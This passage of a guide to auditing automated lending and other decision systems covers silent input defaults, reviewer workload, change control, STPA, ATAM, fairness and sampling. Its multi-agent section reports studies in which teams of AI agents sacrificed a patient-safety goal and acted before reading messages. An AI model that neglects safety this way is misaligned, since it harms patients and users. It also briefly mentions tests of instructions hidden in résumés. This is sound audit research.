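A drill for stopping the system should begin with the person who would notice a problem. For example, the auditor checks whether a credit officer who sees 30 strange refusals on a Saturday can stop the system, or can only email an engineer who is back on Monday. The auditor also checks what happens to waiting applications after a halt. They should stay in the queue, and none should be refused automatically because a time limit ran out.

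### When the document reader fails silently

Suppose a large employer changes the design of its payslips. The document reader can't find the income on the new version and returns a blank. The script fills the blank with $3,150 a month, the median income of applicants when someone wrote the script. No part of the system reports an error, and the log stores only the filled-in figure.

One applicant earns $6,300 a month and pays $945 of it towards debts, or 15%. If the model uses the default income of $3,150 instead, the share becomes 30%, and the estimated risk rises from 7% to 14%. The lender refuses the application, citing "excessive obligations in relation to income", which accurately describes the model's calculation but not the applicant's finances. The default can also help applicants by making them look safer, as it does for someone who earns $2,100 and really pays 45% towards the same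 debts.

Several of the checks could miss this fault. The lender's documents don't mention the script. If the script runs inside the same program as the risk model, it makes no network calls. A replay from the payslip gives the same blank and the same default, so the decision matches. If the fault affects 2% of applications, ten randomly chosen traces have only a

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

chance of including one.

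The failure test shows directly whether the system issues decisions when it cannot read a payslip. The auditor submits invented applications with a payslip that the document reader cannot use, and expects the system to ask for another document or pass the case to staff. Instead, it issues a decision within seconds. The auditor should try several kinds of bad input, such as a sideways photo, a payslip in another language and a gas bill, because the document reader might report an error for a blank page but not for an unfamiliar design. The auditor should run tests that disconnect a part on a copy of the system, so that they don't affect real applicants.

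The auditor then counts how often each income appears in the log. An income of exactly $3,150 appears 2,040 times, while $3,140 and $3,160 appear about 40 times each, so about 2,000 applicants got the default. The auditor has two people read the payslips of 200 of these applicants and reruns their cases with the correct income. If 26 decisions change (13%), about 260 applicants a year get the wrong result, with a likely range of 170 to 350.

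The auditor repeats the failure test for the other parts, asking what happens when each returns nothing, responds late, or returns something old or wrong. *AgentR* (Samanta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) notes that many systems built on language models keep no lasting record of intermediate steps, which makes them hard to audit, reproduce, or recover after an interruption. At the lender, the auditor can restart the reader halfway through a ten-page bank statement and check whether it processes all ten pages.

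### Do reviewers have the time and authority?

The simplest fix is to send applications with unreadable payslips to staff, but staff may not have time for them. The review group already has 12,000 applications, or 240 a week over a 50-week year. If one credit officer clears the queue every Friday, an eight-hour day without breaks allows two minutes for each case. The 2,000 applications with missing incomes would add 40 a week and cut this to 1.7 minutes.

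The officer has two minutes to open the file, compare the payslip with the extracted figures, read the credit record, decide and write down a reason. The auditor can time an experienced officer on 20 files with no pressure to hurry. If a proper review takes ten minutes, 240 cases need 40 hours, a full working week. The lender can employ a full-time reviewer or cut the review group to 48 cases a week, the number one officer can handle on a Friday. If it does neither, the auditor should record that the review can't work as described, however conscientious the officer is.

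If the log records when the officer opened and closed each case, the auditor can look for runs of confirmations a few seconds apart, which may support this finding.

Reviewers also need information and authority. If the screen shows the estimated risk but not the payslip, the officer can't discover that the income figure is a default value. If agreeing takes one click but disagreeing takes a written justification and a manager's signature, a busy officer will tend to agree. The auditor should watch someone overturn a decision from start to finish and ask whether anyone has faced criticism for doing so. Adequate time, information and authority make a useful review possible, but tests of decision quality are needed to show whether reviewers improve decisions.

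### Approving and reversing changes

To check change control, the auditor starts with the changes that were made and looks for the approval of each, because starting with the approvals would miss any change that nobody approved. Suppose the configuration history contains 60 changes in a year and 52 have an approval. The other eight lower the threshold from 10% to 9% in the last week of a quarter and raise it again afterwards. The credit officer had mentioned this practice in an interview, calling it "tightening up".

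The person who approves a change should not be the one who asked for it, and should see test results for the whole system. These rules should cover prompts, default values and thresholds as well as models. If a lender requires three signatures for a new risk model but lets any engineer edit the reader's prompt, an engineer can easily bypass the controls by changing the prompt.

A change of use needs approval too, even if the software stays the same. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) describes losses that occur when retraining, updates or wider use outpace a system's safeguards. If the lender starts accepting self-employed people, who have no payslips, the script could record an income of $3,150 for all of them. The lender can't approve its supplier's changes to the document reader, but it can watch for them and treat them as a reason to audit.

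To test whether the lender can reverse a change, the auditor asks the team to restore last month's version on a copy of the system and records how long it takes. The team must restore all the parts together, because version 6 of the risk model may process inputs from a newer script incorrectly. Decisions already made will still stand, so the lender also needs a way to list everyone whose application went through the faulty version.

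### Hazard analysis with STPA

Failure tests can miss losses that occur while every part works as specified. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft whose software had to shut down the engines on landing. The leg sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was normal for them. The software requirements didn't mention this, so the software treated the signal as a landing and cut the engines 40 metres above the ground.

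STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is a method for finding such problems by looking at who or what controls a system. It has four steps.

**1. Define the losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that someone with a stake in the system finds unacceptable, such as refusing a loan to a person who could have repaid it. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. One hazard is that the lender decides an application using figures that are not the applicant's.

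**2. Control structure diagram.** This diagram shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back. Drawing it can be enough to reveal that someone must make decisions without the necessary information, or that someone has the information but no power to act.

**3. Identify unsafe control actions.** A control action can be unsafe in four ways:

| Problem | Example at the lender |
|---|---|
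| Nobody takes the action when it is needed | The software does not send an application to staff when the reader has failed |
| Someone or something takes it when it is unsafe | The software refuses an applicant when the reader has found no income |
| The timing or order is wrong | The letter goes out before staff have decided |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | The lender ends a halt on automatic decisions while the reader is still failing |

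Each entry should name the controller, the type of problem, the action, the context and the resulting hazard. The context has to describe the true situation. "When the reader has found no income" is correct, but "when the software has the wrong income" assumes a cause.

**4. Find the loss scenarios.** The analysts work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. Leveson and Thomas list ways a controller can end up with false information, including when data never arrives and the controller assumes a default value. An analyst using this list could therefore have predicted the lender's fault before the lender built anything. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a more formal structure for these scenarios, partly to help reviewers spot gaps.

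STPA also works on software built around a language model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies it to an AI tool for safety analysis. The hazards it found include an unlogged call to the model and a report emailed while errors remain unresolved.

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has found more causes than older methods in comparisons, at much lower cost, though they teach and promote the method. STPA is probably worth the effort when software, staff and managers can all change a decision and mistakes do serious harm. An auditor with little time can analyse a single action, such as issuing a refusal, with one person from each team. For a score that staff only consult, case tracing and failure tests may be enough.

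### Scenario-based evaluation with ATAM

The Architecture Tradeoff Analysis Method (ATAM) asks whether a design can meet several goals at once. Kazman, Klein and Clements (2000), in *ATAM*, set out nine steps:

1. The evaluators explain the method.
2. A manager presents the goals of the business.
3. The architect presents the architecture.
4. The architect identifies the main design approaches.
5. The group breaks the goals down into specific scenarios and ranks them.
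6. The evaluators analyse how the design handles the top scenarios.
7. A wider group, including users and maintenance staff, suggests more scenarios and votes on them.
8. The evaluators analyse the winners.
9. They present the results.

The fifth step produces a "utility tree". At the lender, one branch might run from reliability to reader failures to this scenario: "The reader is down for an hour at midday, and no applicant gets a decision based on a missing figure." The group rates each scenario high, medium or low for importance and for how hard it will be to achieve. Other scenarios cover expected growth, such as twice as many applications, or extreme events, such as the supplier withdrawing the reader overnight. When the group votes, each person gets votes equal to 30% of the number of scenarios, rounded up, so 18 scenarios give everyone six votes.

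The evaluators look for sensitivity points, Kazman and colleagues' term for design choices that strongly affect a goal. A choice that affects two goals differently is a tradeoff point, such as how long the lender's system waits for the document reader. Waiting 60 seconds instead of 10 would leave fewer incomes blank but delay applicants' answers. The evaluators record the choice as a risk if nobody has thought through its consequences.

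A typical ATAM takes one day with a small group, then two days with a larger one after a break of several weeks. With the group sizes that Kazman and colleagues suggest, this comes to roughly 22 to 35 person-days of meetings if everyone attends throughout. That is reasonable before building or redesigning a system, when changes are still easy to make, but too much for a routine yearly audit. For an existing system, Kazman and colleagues note that someone often has to recover and verify the architecture first. Otherwise the group could spend three days evaluating an architecture that doesn't match the actual system.

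AI can make the method much cheaper. Kakran, Miryala and Vaidyanathan (2026), in *Agents as Architecture Evaluators*, had four AI agents play the roles of customer, manager, architect and evaluation team. Each run took under five minutes and cost less than $0.50, and the reports scored 4.5 out of 5 for relevance and 3.9 for completeness. The agents worked from structured summaries of systems in published case studies, so they could not have noticed if a summary was wrong. After recovering the architecture, an auditor could use such agents to suggest scenarios. Systems of AI agents behave unpredictably and keep changing, so they may need scenarios that the original method lacks. *AgentArcEval* (2025) offers a catalogue of these scenarios and tries it on a tax assistant.

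### Systems of several agents

The lender's document reader is a single language model. Other operators divide such work among several agents, which are models that can use tools and pass tasks to one another. Each agent may do its own task well while none checks the overall result.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams in which one agent managed eight others. All the agents in a team ran on the same model, and the experiment covered five of Anthropic's Claude models. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose which one to sacrifice.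 Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, and the safety goal required treating at least 27 of them. Treating only those 27 at $4,000 each and discharging the other 73 patients at $500 each would still cost $1,445 per patient on average.

Teams of agents sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the experiment, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for a team's program than for a single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. An auditor therefore can't infer how a team will behave from tests of one agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

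The main cause in the sepsis task seems to have been diffusion of responsibility. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they noticed. Single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on average across the five models, but 4 points higher after Srinivasan and colleagues adjusted for those three behaviours. The link between these behaviours and the scores was weaker in the news task.

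Having agents review each other's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to write down the safety requirements and make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change any part of it. This brought teams back to the level of single agents in the sepsis task, but in the news task it closed only part of the gap for one model. Results were broadly similar in ten further tasks, in which agents wrote consulting proposals, where there was a gap to close.

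*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that work for different people and share a scarce resource. It compared one coordinator serving everybody with a team in which each person had their own agent, using 77 scenarios in four settings. The table gives results for Claude Opus 5, with teams whose agents could message each other.

| Setting | Measure | Coordinator | Team |
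|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible plan | 92% | 81% |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84% | 71% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants placed group orders and bookings, and the coordinator honoured a particular person's request about twice as often as teams did. In 94–99% of cases, someone had sent the request to the agent that completed the order. But the request was in the text that agent was working from in only 47–67% of cases, because agents often completed the order before reading their messages. When Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases and blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages, Opus 5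 honoured the request in 73% of them, compared with 46% when they reran the cases without the block.

Other remedies worked in one setting but not in another. A lead agent helped researchers share the budget, but letting only a lead complete the order barely helped the personal assistants. In the clinic, stricter booking instructions raised the team's success rate to 95%, higher than the coordinator's. An operator therefore can't assume that adding a lead agent will solve the problem.

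An auditor of such a system should ask which agent is responsible for the final result, whether that agent has the power to correct the others, and whether it tests the whole system. The log should also show what information each agent had when it acted, because a record that one agent sent a warning does not prove that another agent read it.

### How architecture audits go wrong

The most basic mistake is to audit the diagram instead of the system. Even an auditor who interviews every team can make this mistake if the teams all describe the same outdated design. Auditors can check a draft report by marking each statement about the system with the record or test that supports it. The report should identify any statement that rests only on a document or an interview.

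Another mistake is to rely on a test copy that has the same files as the live system but lacks, for example, its connection to the credit bureau. *AI Audit Leaflet* (2026), a working draft of an audit method, calls for tests on the deployed system in its full configuration, including prompts and any documents the model retrieves. An auditor who has to test a copy should list how it differs from the live system.

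Auditors may also accept a corrected diagram as a repair. Ghimire and Damian cite an industrial study in which fewer than half of the detected violations had disappeared four months later, and architects often changed the architecture model rather than the code. If the lender responds to the finding about missing incomes by adding the script to its diagram, the diagram will be accurate, but the system will still assign an income of $3,150 to the next applicant with an unreadable payslip.

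## Auditing the quality of decisions

A system that matches its architecture diagram can still make poor decisions. To judge a decision, the auditor needs a correct answer to compare it with. Few decisions have a known correct answer, so the auditor usually has to choose one, and a poor choice can make a failing system look sound.

### Where to find the right answer

| Source | At the lender | Main weakness |
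|---|---|---|
| Later outcomes | Whether the borrower repaid | They take a year or more, and refused applicants have none |
| Blind re-decision | Experienced officers decide again from the original documents | Experts disagree, and may share the same mistakes |
| Appeals | Refusals that the lender reversed | Few people appeal, and nobody appeals an approval |

Later outcomes are the best test of risk estimates because they don't depend on anyone's opinion, but they only work for groups of cases. A panel is better for a single file, for example to check whether an applicant met the lender's rules. The auditor removes the system's estimate and the original decision from the file and gives it to two officers, who review it separately. A colleague settles any disagreement. The auditor should also report how often the two officers agreed. If they agree on 85% of files, a system that agrees with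 each of them on 84% does about as well as another officer would.

Experts can disagree over simple cases. For their hiring audit, Roy and colleagues asked 15 specialists to compare pairs of résumés in which one version lacked a required qualification or had an added preferred one. The form highlighted the edited text, yet only about 80% of the judgements matched the intended ranking.

Appeals help auditors find faults but are a poor measure of how common they are. Suppose 900 of the 30,000 refused applicants appeal and 270 win. This suggests that at least 270 refusals, or 0.9%, were wrong. The 30% success rate can't be applied to all refusals, because people with a strong case are more likely to appeal. The staff who hear appeals can usually see the original decision, which may sway them.

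### A wrong target in health care

American hospitals and insurers use scoring algorithms to choose patients for programmes that give people with complex illnesses extra nurses and appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one of the most widely used. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the later health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital.

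The hospital automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores. At that level, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. The algorithm did not use race. Its manufacturer had trained it to predict the cost of each patient's care in the coming year, as a stand-in for need, and it predicted cost about equally well for both groups. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients.

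Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute this to barriers such as poverty and distrust, and to how the health system treats Black patients. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' need. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

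The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and got the same result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which cut the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%. An auditor may be able to find such a fault with a small dataset. According to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025), a method called AEquity could identify cost as the more biased target from the records of 1,024 patients.

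This algorithm would have passed an audit that compared its scores only with costs. The auditor should write down what the operator wants to know and what the model predicts, then check whether the two differ for any group.

### The Epic sepsis model

In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes hospital records software, released a model that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays and found an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.63. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random patient with sepsis higher than a random patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026), Epic had reported an AUC of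 0.76 to 0.83. The review pooled three outside studies and got 0.65.

The model performed worse in practice than one would expect from its AUC. According to the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, it missed 1,709 of 2,552 cases (67%) while raising alerts for 18% of patients. That works out to roughly one correct alert in eight.

Part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so a warning based on the order may come too late to help. An auditor should check that every input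 was available early enough for the prediction to be useful.

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one in all four systems. Despite the 2021 finding, more than 100 organisations still used the original version in August 2025, by Epic's count, while 95 used the new one.

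The new study's method of identifying sepsis is also imperfect. It counts patients as having sepsis only if staff ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it misses those whose sepsis went untreated. An alert may also prompt staff to place those orders, which then count as confirmation that the alert was right. Wong and colleagues acknowledge both problems, though they found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals switched models.

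### Applicants the lender refused

Because the 30,000 refused applicants have no outcomes, the default rate won't reveal whether the model turns away reliable people.

The most reliable remedy is an experiment. The lender approves 500 of the 12,000 applications in the review group at random, whatever the model or the staff recommend, and waits for the results. If 11% of these borrowers default, each loan brings in

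0.89 × $500 − 0.11 × $4,500 = −$50,

so the lender loses $25,000 in total. Further from the threshold the price rises. At a risk of 30%, each loan loses $1,000, and nearly a third of the borrowers end up with a debt they can't repay. The lender can't reasonably run the experiment on applicants like these, so their outcomes stay unknown.

Credit bureau records may show how refused applicants handled loans from other lenders. These records cost little to obtain, but the applicants who found a loan elsewhere were probably safer than those who didn't, and their loans may have had different terms.

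Auditors can also compare the decisions of strict and lenient staff. Suppose two officers are each randomly assigned 1,000 similar applicants. One approves 500, of whom 35 default (7%), and the other approves 700, of whom 63 default (9%). The lenient officer's 200 extra approvals lead to 28 extra defaults, a rate of 14%, so lending to these applicants loses money. This calculation assumes that the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, which isn't always true.

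Without any of this, the auditor can only estimate the missing outcomes from borrowers with similar figures. The estimate will be wrong if an officer refused people over something the log doesn't record, such as an evasive phone call, so reporting a range is better. If similar borrowers defaulted at 11%, the auditor might also calculate the results at 8% and 14%. The refused loans would have earned $100 each at 8%, making the refusals a mistake, but lost $200 each at 14%.

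### Weighting errors by their cost

A default costs the lender $4,500 and a wrongful refusal costs it $500 in lost profit, but plain accuracy counts the two errors equally. Suppose the lender tries two models on 1,000 applicants whose outcomes it knows.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, then defaulted | 40 | 25 |
| Refused, would have repaid | 60 | 135 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 84% |
| Cost to the lender | $210,000 | $180,000 |

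Model B makes 60 more errors than model A but saves the lender $30,000. That figure leaves out the costs to applicants. Someone who is wrongly refused may have to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. If that costs them more than $400 each on average, model A is cheaper overall. A full account would also include the harm to people who take on a loan and default. The auditor should show whose costs the lender counted, because that choice can change which model looks better.

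Hospitals make a similar choice when they set the level at which a sepsis alert goes off. Wong and colleagues chose a level that would catch 60% of cases in advance. At that level, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. A lower level would catch more cases but raise more false alarms.

The results also depend on whether the audit counts hospital stays or individual predictions. Epic's sepsis model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.86 for the second version when each hospital stay counts once, but 0.62 when each prediction counts separately. Counted by prediction, there were about 24 false alerts for every true one, which is closer than the 0.86 to what a nurse answering the alerts experiences.

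### Calibration

To test calibration, the auditor groups loans by estimated risk and compares the expected number of defaults with the actual number. The lender's 70,000 loans might look like this:

| Estimated risk | Loans | Average estimate | Expected defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 4% | 38,000 | 2% | 760 | 750 |
| 4% to under 8% | 25,000 | 6% | 1,500 | 1,540 |
| 8% to under 10% | 5,000 | 9% | 450 | 575 |
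| 10% or more, approved by staff | 2,000 | 11% | 220 | 180 |

The model predicted 2,930 defaults in total and 3,045 occurred, a difference of only 4%. The total doesn't show that borrowers just below the threshold, where the lender had already failed its criterion, defaulted 28% more often than the model predicted.

A score can rank people well without being calibrated. With the second version of Epic's sepsis model, the threshold that caught 60% of cases was 14 out of 100 in one health system and 37 in another. A hospital that copied its threshold from elsewhere could miss many patients or flood its staff with alerts. Roy and colleagues found similar variation among language models that scored résumés out of 100. The threshold that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject ranged from 53 to 73. So if the lender replaces one model with another, it can't assume that the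 old threshold still makes sense.

### Consistency on repeated and near-identical cases

High accuracy on a single try doesn't guarantee a dependable system. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 language models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam. The questions came in 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If a model gets c of its six answers right, the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct is

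C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. With five right answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but this chance is only 5 ÷ 15 = 33%. Multiplying the results for the four variants gives the chance of 16 correct answers in a row across a family.

| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
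| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had fallen at random, it would have scored about 70%. It did better because it tended to fail the same few questions each time. Across all the models, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong and half from answers that varied between runs. Rerunning a case can expose answers that vary but not a mistake that the model repeats every time, so the auditor also needs the right answer.

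These rates exaggerate how often models fail in ordinary use, since Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly. Individual people answered 91% of the original questions correctly. Even so, nearly three-quarters of the models' wrong answers involved misreading an image, which matters for a system that reads photographs of payslips. If the lender's document reader reads 98% of pages correctly and its errors are independent, it will read a 12-page bank statement without a mistake 78% of the time.

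At the lender, the auditor can run a few hundred stored applications five times each, then run near-identical copies. One copy might have a scan instead of a photo, another the same debts in a different order, and another an income one dollar higher. The auditor counts how many applications get a different decision in any run and measures how much the estimates change.

### An audit of résumé screening

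Besides checking for consistency, auditors have to change inputs that should affect the decision and check that the result moves in the right direction. A screener that approves everyone is perfectly consistent but would fail this second test.

Roy and colleagues did both in their November 2026 audit, alongside their tests of instructions hidden in résumés. They took 14 job descriptions from India, in fields from software to surgery, and wrote a baseline résumé for each that had every required qualification. They then made 14 edited versions of each baseline by removing up to three required qualifications or adding up to three preferred ones. Four language models judged the resulting 210 résumés 20 times each. They compared six ways of asking the models for a judgement: shortlist or reject, a grade from 1 to 5, a score out of 100, a checklist of qualifications, a choice between two candidates,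 and a ranking of four.

The table gives the share of the 14 jobs in which the average judgement fell after the résumé lost three required qualifications.

| Model | Shortlist or reject | Grade | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 36% | 71% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 14% | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 79% | 93% | 100% |

For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3 gave the candidate an average score of 72.0 with the three qualifications and 59.5 without them, but it shortlisted the candidate every time. An employer who saw only the yes-or-no answer would not know anything had changed. The checklist was not a safe alternative, because the models noticed missing qualifications 26% to 87% of the time.

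Asking the models to compare résumés introduced another fault. All four chose the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them chose it less than half the time when it came first. An employer could run each pair in both orders and have a person review the pairs with contradictory results.

The evidence on names was less clear. Roy and colleagues conclude that there was little or no bias, and they found no significant difference between caste groups in tests with Indian surnames. But in a parallel test with American names, 29 comparisons between groups were significant. All 29 were for Nemotron-3-Ultra, so an average over the four models can hide a problem in the one an employer uses. Nemotron-3-Ultra gave the same surgeon's résumé a median score of 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names.

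The audit used invented résumés, so it can't show whether the candidates the models preferred would have done the job better.

Irrelevant differences between applications can be harder to foresee than differences in names. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*, Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) had eleven models write cover letters and nine models judge them, for ten jobs with 50 candidates each. In the worst pairing of writing and judging models, about 1.8 of 25 qualified candidates lost their place because of which model wrote their letter.

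### Differences between groups

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (2025) describes the city's attempt to build a fair model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and returned the totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

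These are the figures for the city's first model:

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of the whole group that it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate that it flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

A flag was more likely to be wrong for a Dutch applicant, but on every other measure non-Dutch applicants did worse. This can happen when the groups differ in how many applications deserve investigation. The figures imply a share of about 60% for non-Dutch applicants in this data and 47% for Dutch ones. Let p be that share, w the share of flags that are wrong, and s the share of deserving cases that the model flags. The share of people with nothing to investigate who still get a flag is then

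p/(1 − p) × w/(1 − w) × s.

If a third of flags are wrong in both groups and the model catches half of the applicants who deserve investigation in each, it will still flag 38% of the non-Dutch applicants who have nothing to investigate, and 22% of the Dutch ones. A more accurate model can narrow several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports goes too far in concluding that reducing one kind of bias will always increase another. But if p, the share of applicants who deserve investigation, differs between the groups and the model makes mistakes, these three error measures can't all be equal across the groups.

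Even p is uncertain, because the city had labels only for people it had investigated, and the labels its staff gave were partly subjective. More than half of the cases in the training data were labelled as worth investigating, but staff had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients.

The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it considered needless investigations harmful. After it reweighted the training data, the gap between Western and non-Western nationalities almost vanished on past applications, but the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew. The city wrote in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating.

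The city then used the model on all new applications from June to August 2023, and the bias reversed. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. Investigations increased, but the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city shelved the project that November. A good result on past cases was not enough, so an auditor should repeat the group comparison on live decisions, and keep repeating it in case the results change.

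A lender's auditor can start by comparing borrowers with the same estimated risk. If the estimate is 9% but only 6% of borrowers over 60 default, the model overstates their risk, and the lender is probably refusing some older applicants who would have been good customers.

### How many cases to check

Suppose each decision has a probability p of being wrong. The chance that a random sample of n decisions contains no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out an error rate of p with 95% confidence, the auditor needs this chance to be no more than 5%:

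(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p).

For an error rate of 5%, this gives 58.4, so the auditor needs 59 cases without an error. For 1%, the number is 299, as with the replays. If one error turns up, the auditor would need 93 cases with no more than that one error to rule out a rate of 5%. The auditor should fix the sample size and the number of errors allowed before starting, to avoid the temptation to keep adding cases until the result looks good.

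A sample that is large enough overall may be too small for a particular group. Suppose the auditor checks 400 decisions and finds no errors, but only 32 of them concern applicants over 70. For this group the highest error rate that the result can't rule out is

1 − 0.05^(1/32) = 8.9%.

The audit found no mistakes, but almost one in eleven decisions about older applicants could still be wrong. To rule out a 5% error rate for this group as well, the auditor has to check another 27 of their cases and find no mistakes.

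Deliberately drawing extra cases from one part of the population is called oversampling. It makes sense for refusals, where a mistake does the applicant most harm, if a plain random sample would contain too few to test the criterion. It also makes sense near the threshold, where a small error can reverse the decision. The auditor then has to correct for it when estimating the overall error rate. For example, suppose the panel reviews 300 of the 12,000 applications nearest the threshold and finds 24 errors (8%), then reviews 300 of the other 88,000 and finds three (1%). Simply adding them up gives 27 errors in 600, or 4.5%. The correct estimate gives each part its real weight:

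0.12 × 8% + 0.88 × 1% = 1.8%.

### Model alone, staff alone, or both

Staff review is worth its cost only if it improves decisions. The experiment with 500 random approvals can test this, because it supplies the missing outcomes. Before approving the loans, the lender records what the model recommends. One group of officers then makes recommendations without seeing the model's estimate, and another group makes them with the estimate. Both groups need the time and authority they normally have, and the lender should assign the files at random. Of the 500 borrowers, 55 default. The table shows what the lender would have earned by following each set of recommendations.

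| Who decides | Approvals | Defaults among them | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 250 | 22 | $15,000 |
| Staff alone | 300 | 32 | −$10,000 |
| Staff who see the estimate | 260 | 21 | $25,000 |

Officers who see the estimate do best, but they beat the model alone by only $10,000. Each additional default turns a gain of $500 into a loss of $4,500, so two more defaults by chance would erase that lead. The lender would need a much larger experiment to know whether the officers' review improves on the model alone. If the screen also shows reasons for the estimate, those may change the officers' decisions and would need a separate test.

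According to the calibration table, staff approved 2,000 applicants whom the threshold would have refused, and 9% of them defaulted. The 2,000 loans earned an average of $50 each, so staff seem to have chosen well.

People don't always correct a model's faults. In the health-care case, doctors made the final choice about many patients, and 19.2% of those who joined the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that picking at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and chance could explain the difference between the two figures. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

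A model can also give a warning before staff act and still not improve the outcome. In the cases that Epic's second version caught, its warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the health system, before doctors first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test. Wong and colleagues did not measure whether doctors acted on the warnings or whether fewer patients died.

Amsterdam's earlier tests had shown that staff were biased too, though in a different way from the model, wrongly investigating women more often than men. But the city couldn't compare the two during the pilot, because the model completely replaced the staff's screening and left no human decisions from the same months. The city could have kept some by sending a small random share of applications to staff who didn't see the model's score.

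## Testing whether an explanation is true of the model

A lender can make good decisions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Each of the lender's 30,000 refusal letters names two inputs, and the auditor has to find out whether those inputs drove the model's estimate. If they did, the letter is faithful to the model.

Reading the letters won't show whether their explanations are true of the model, because a plausible explanation can be false. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026) points out that someone who sees an odd explanation can't tell whether the model or the explanation is flawed. If a letter cites the number of times an applicant moved house, the model may rely on that, or the letter software may have picked the wrong input. A false explanation that looks sensible is a greater risk, since nobody will query it.

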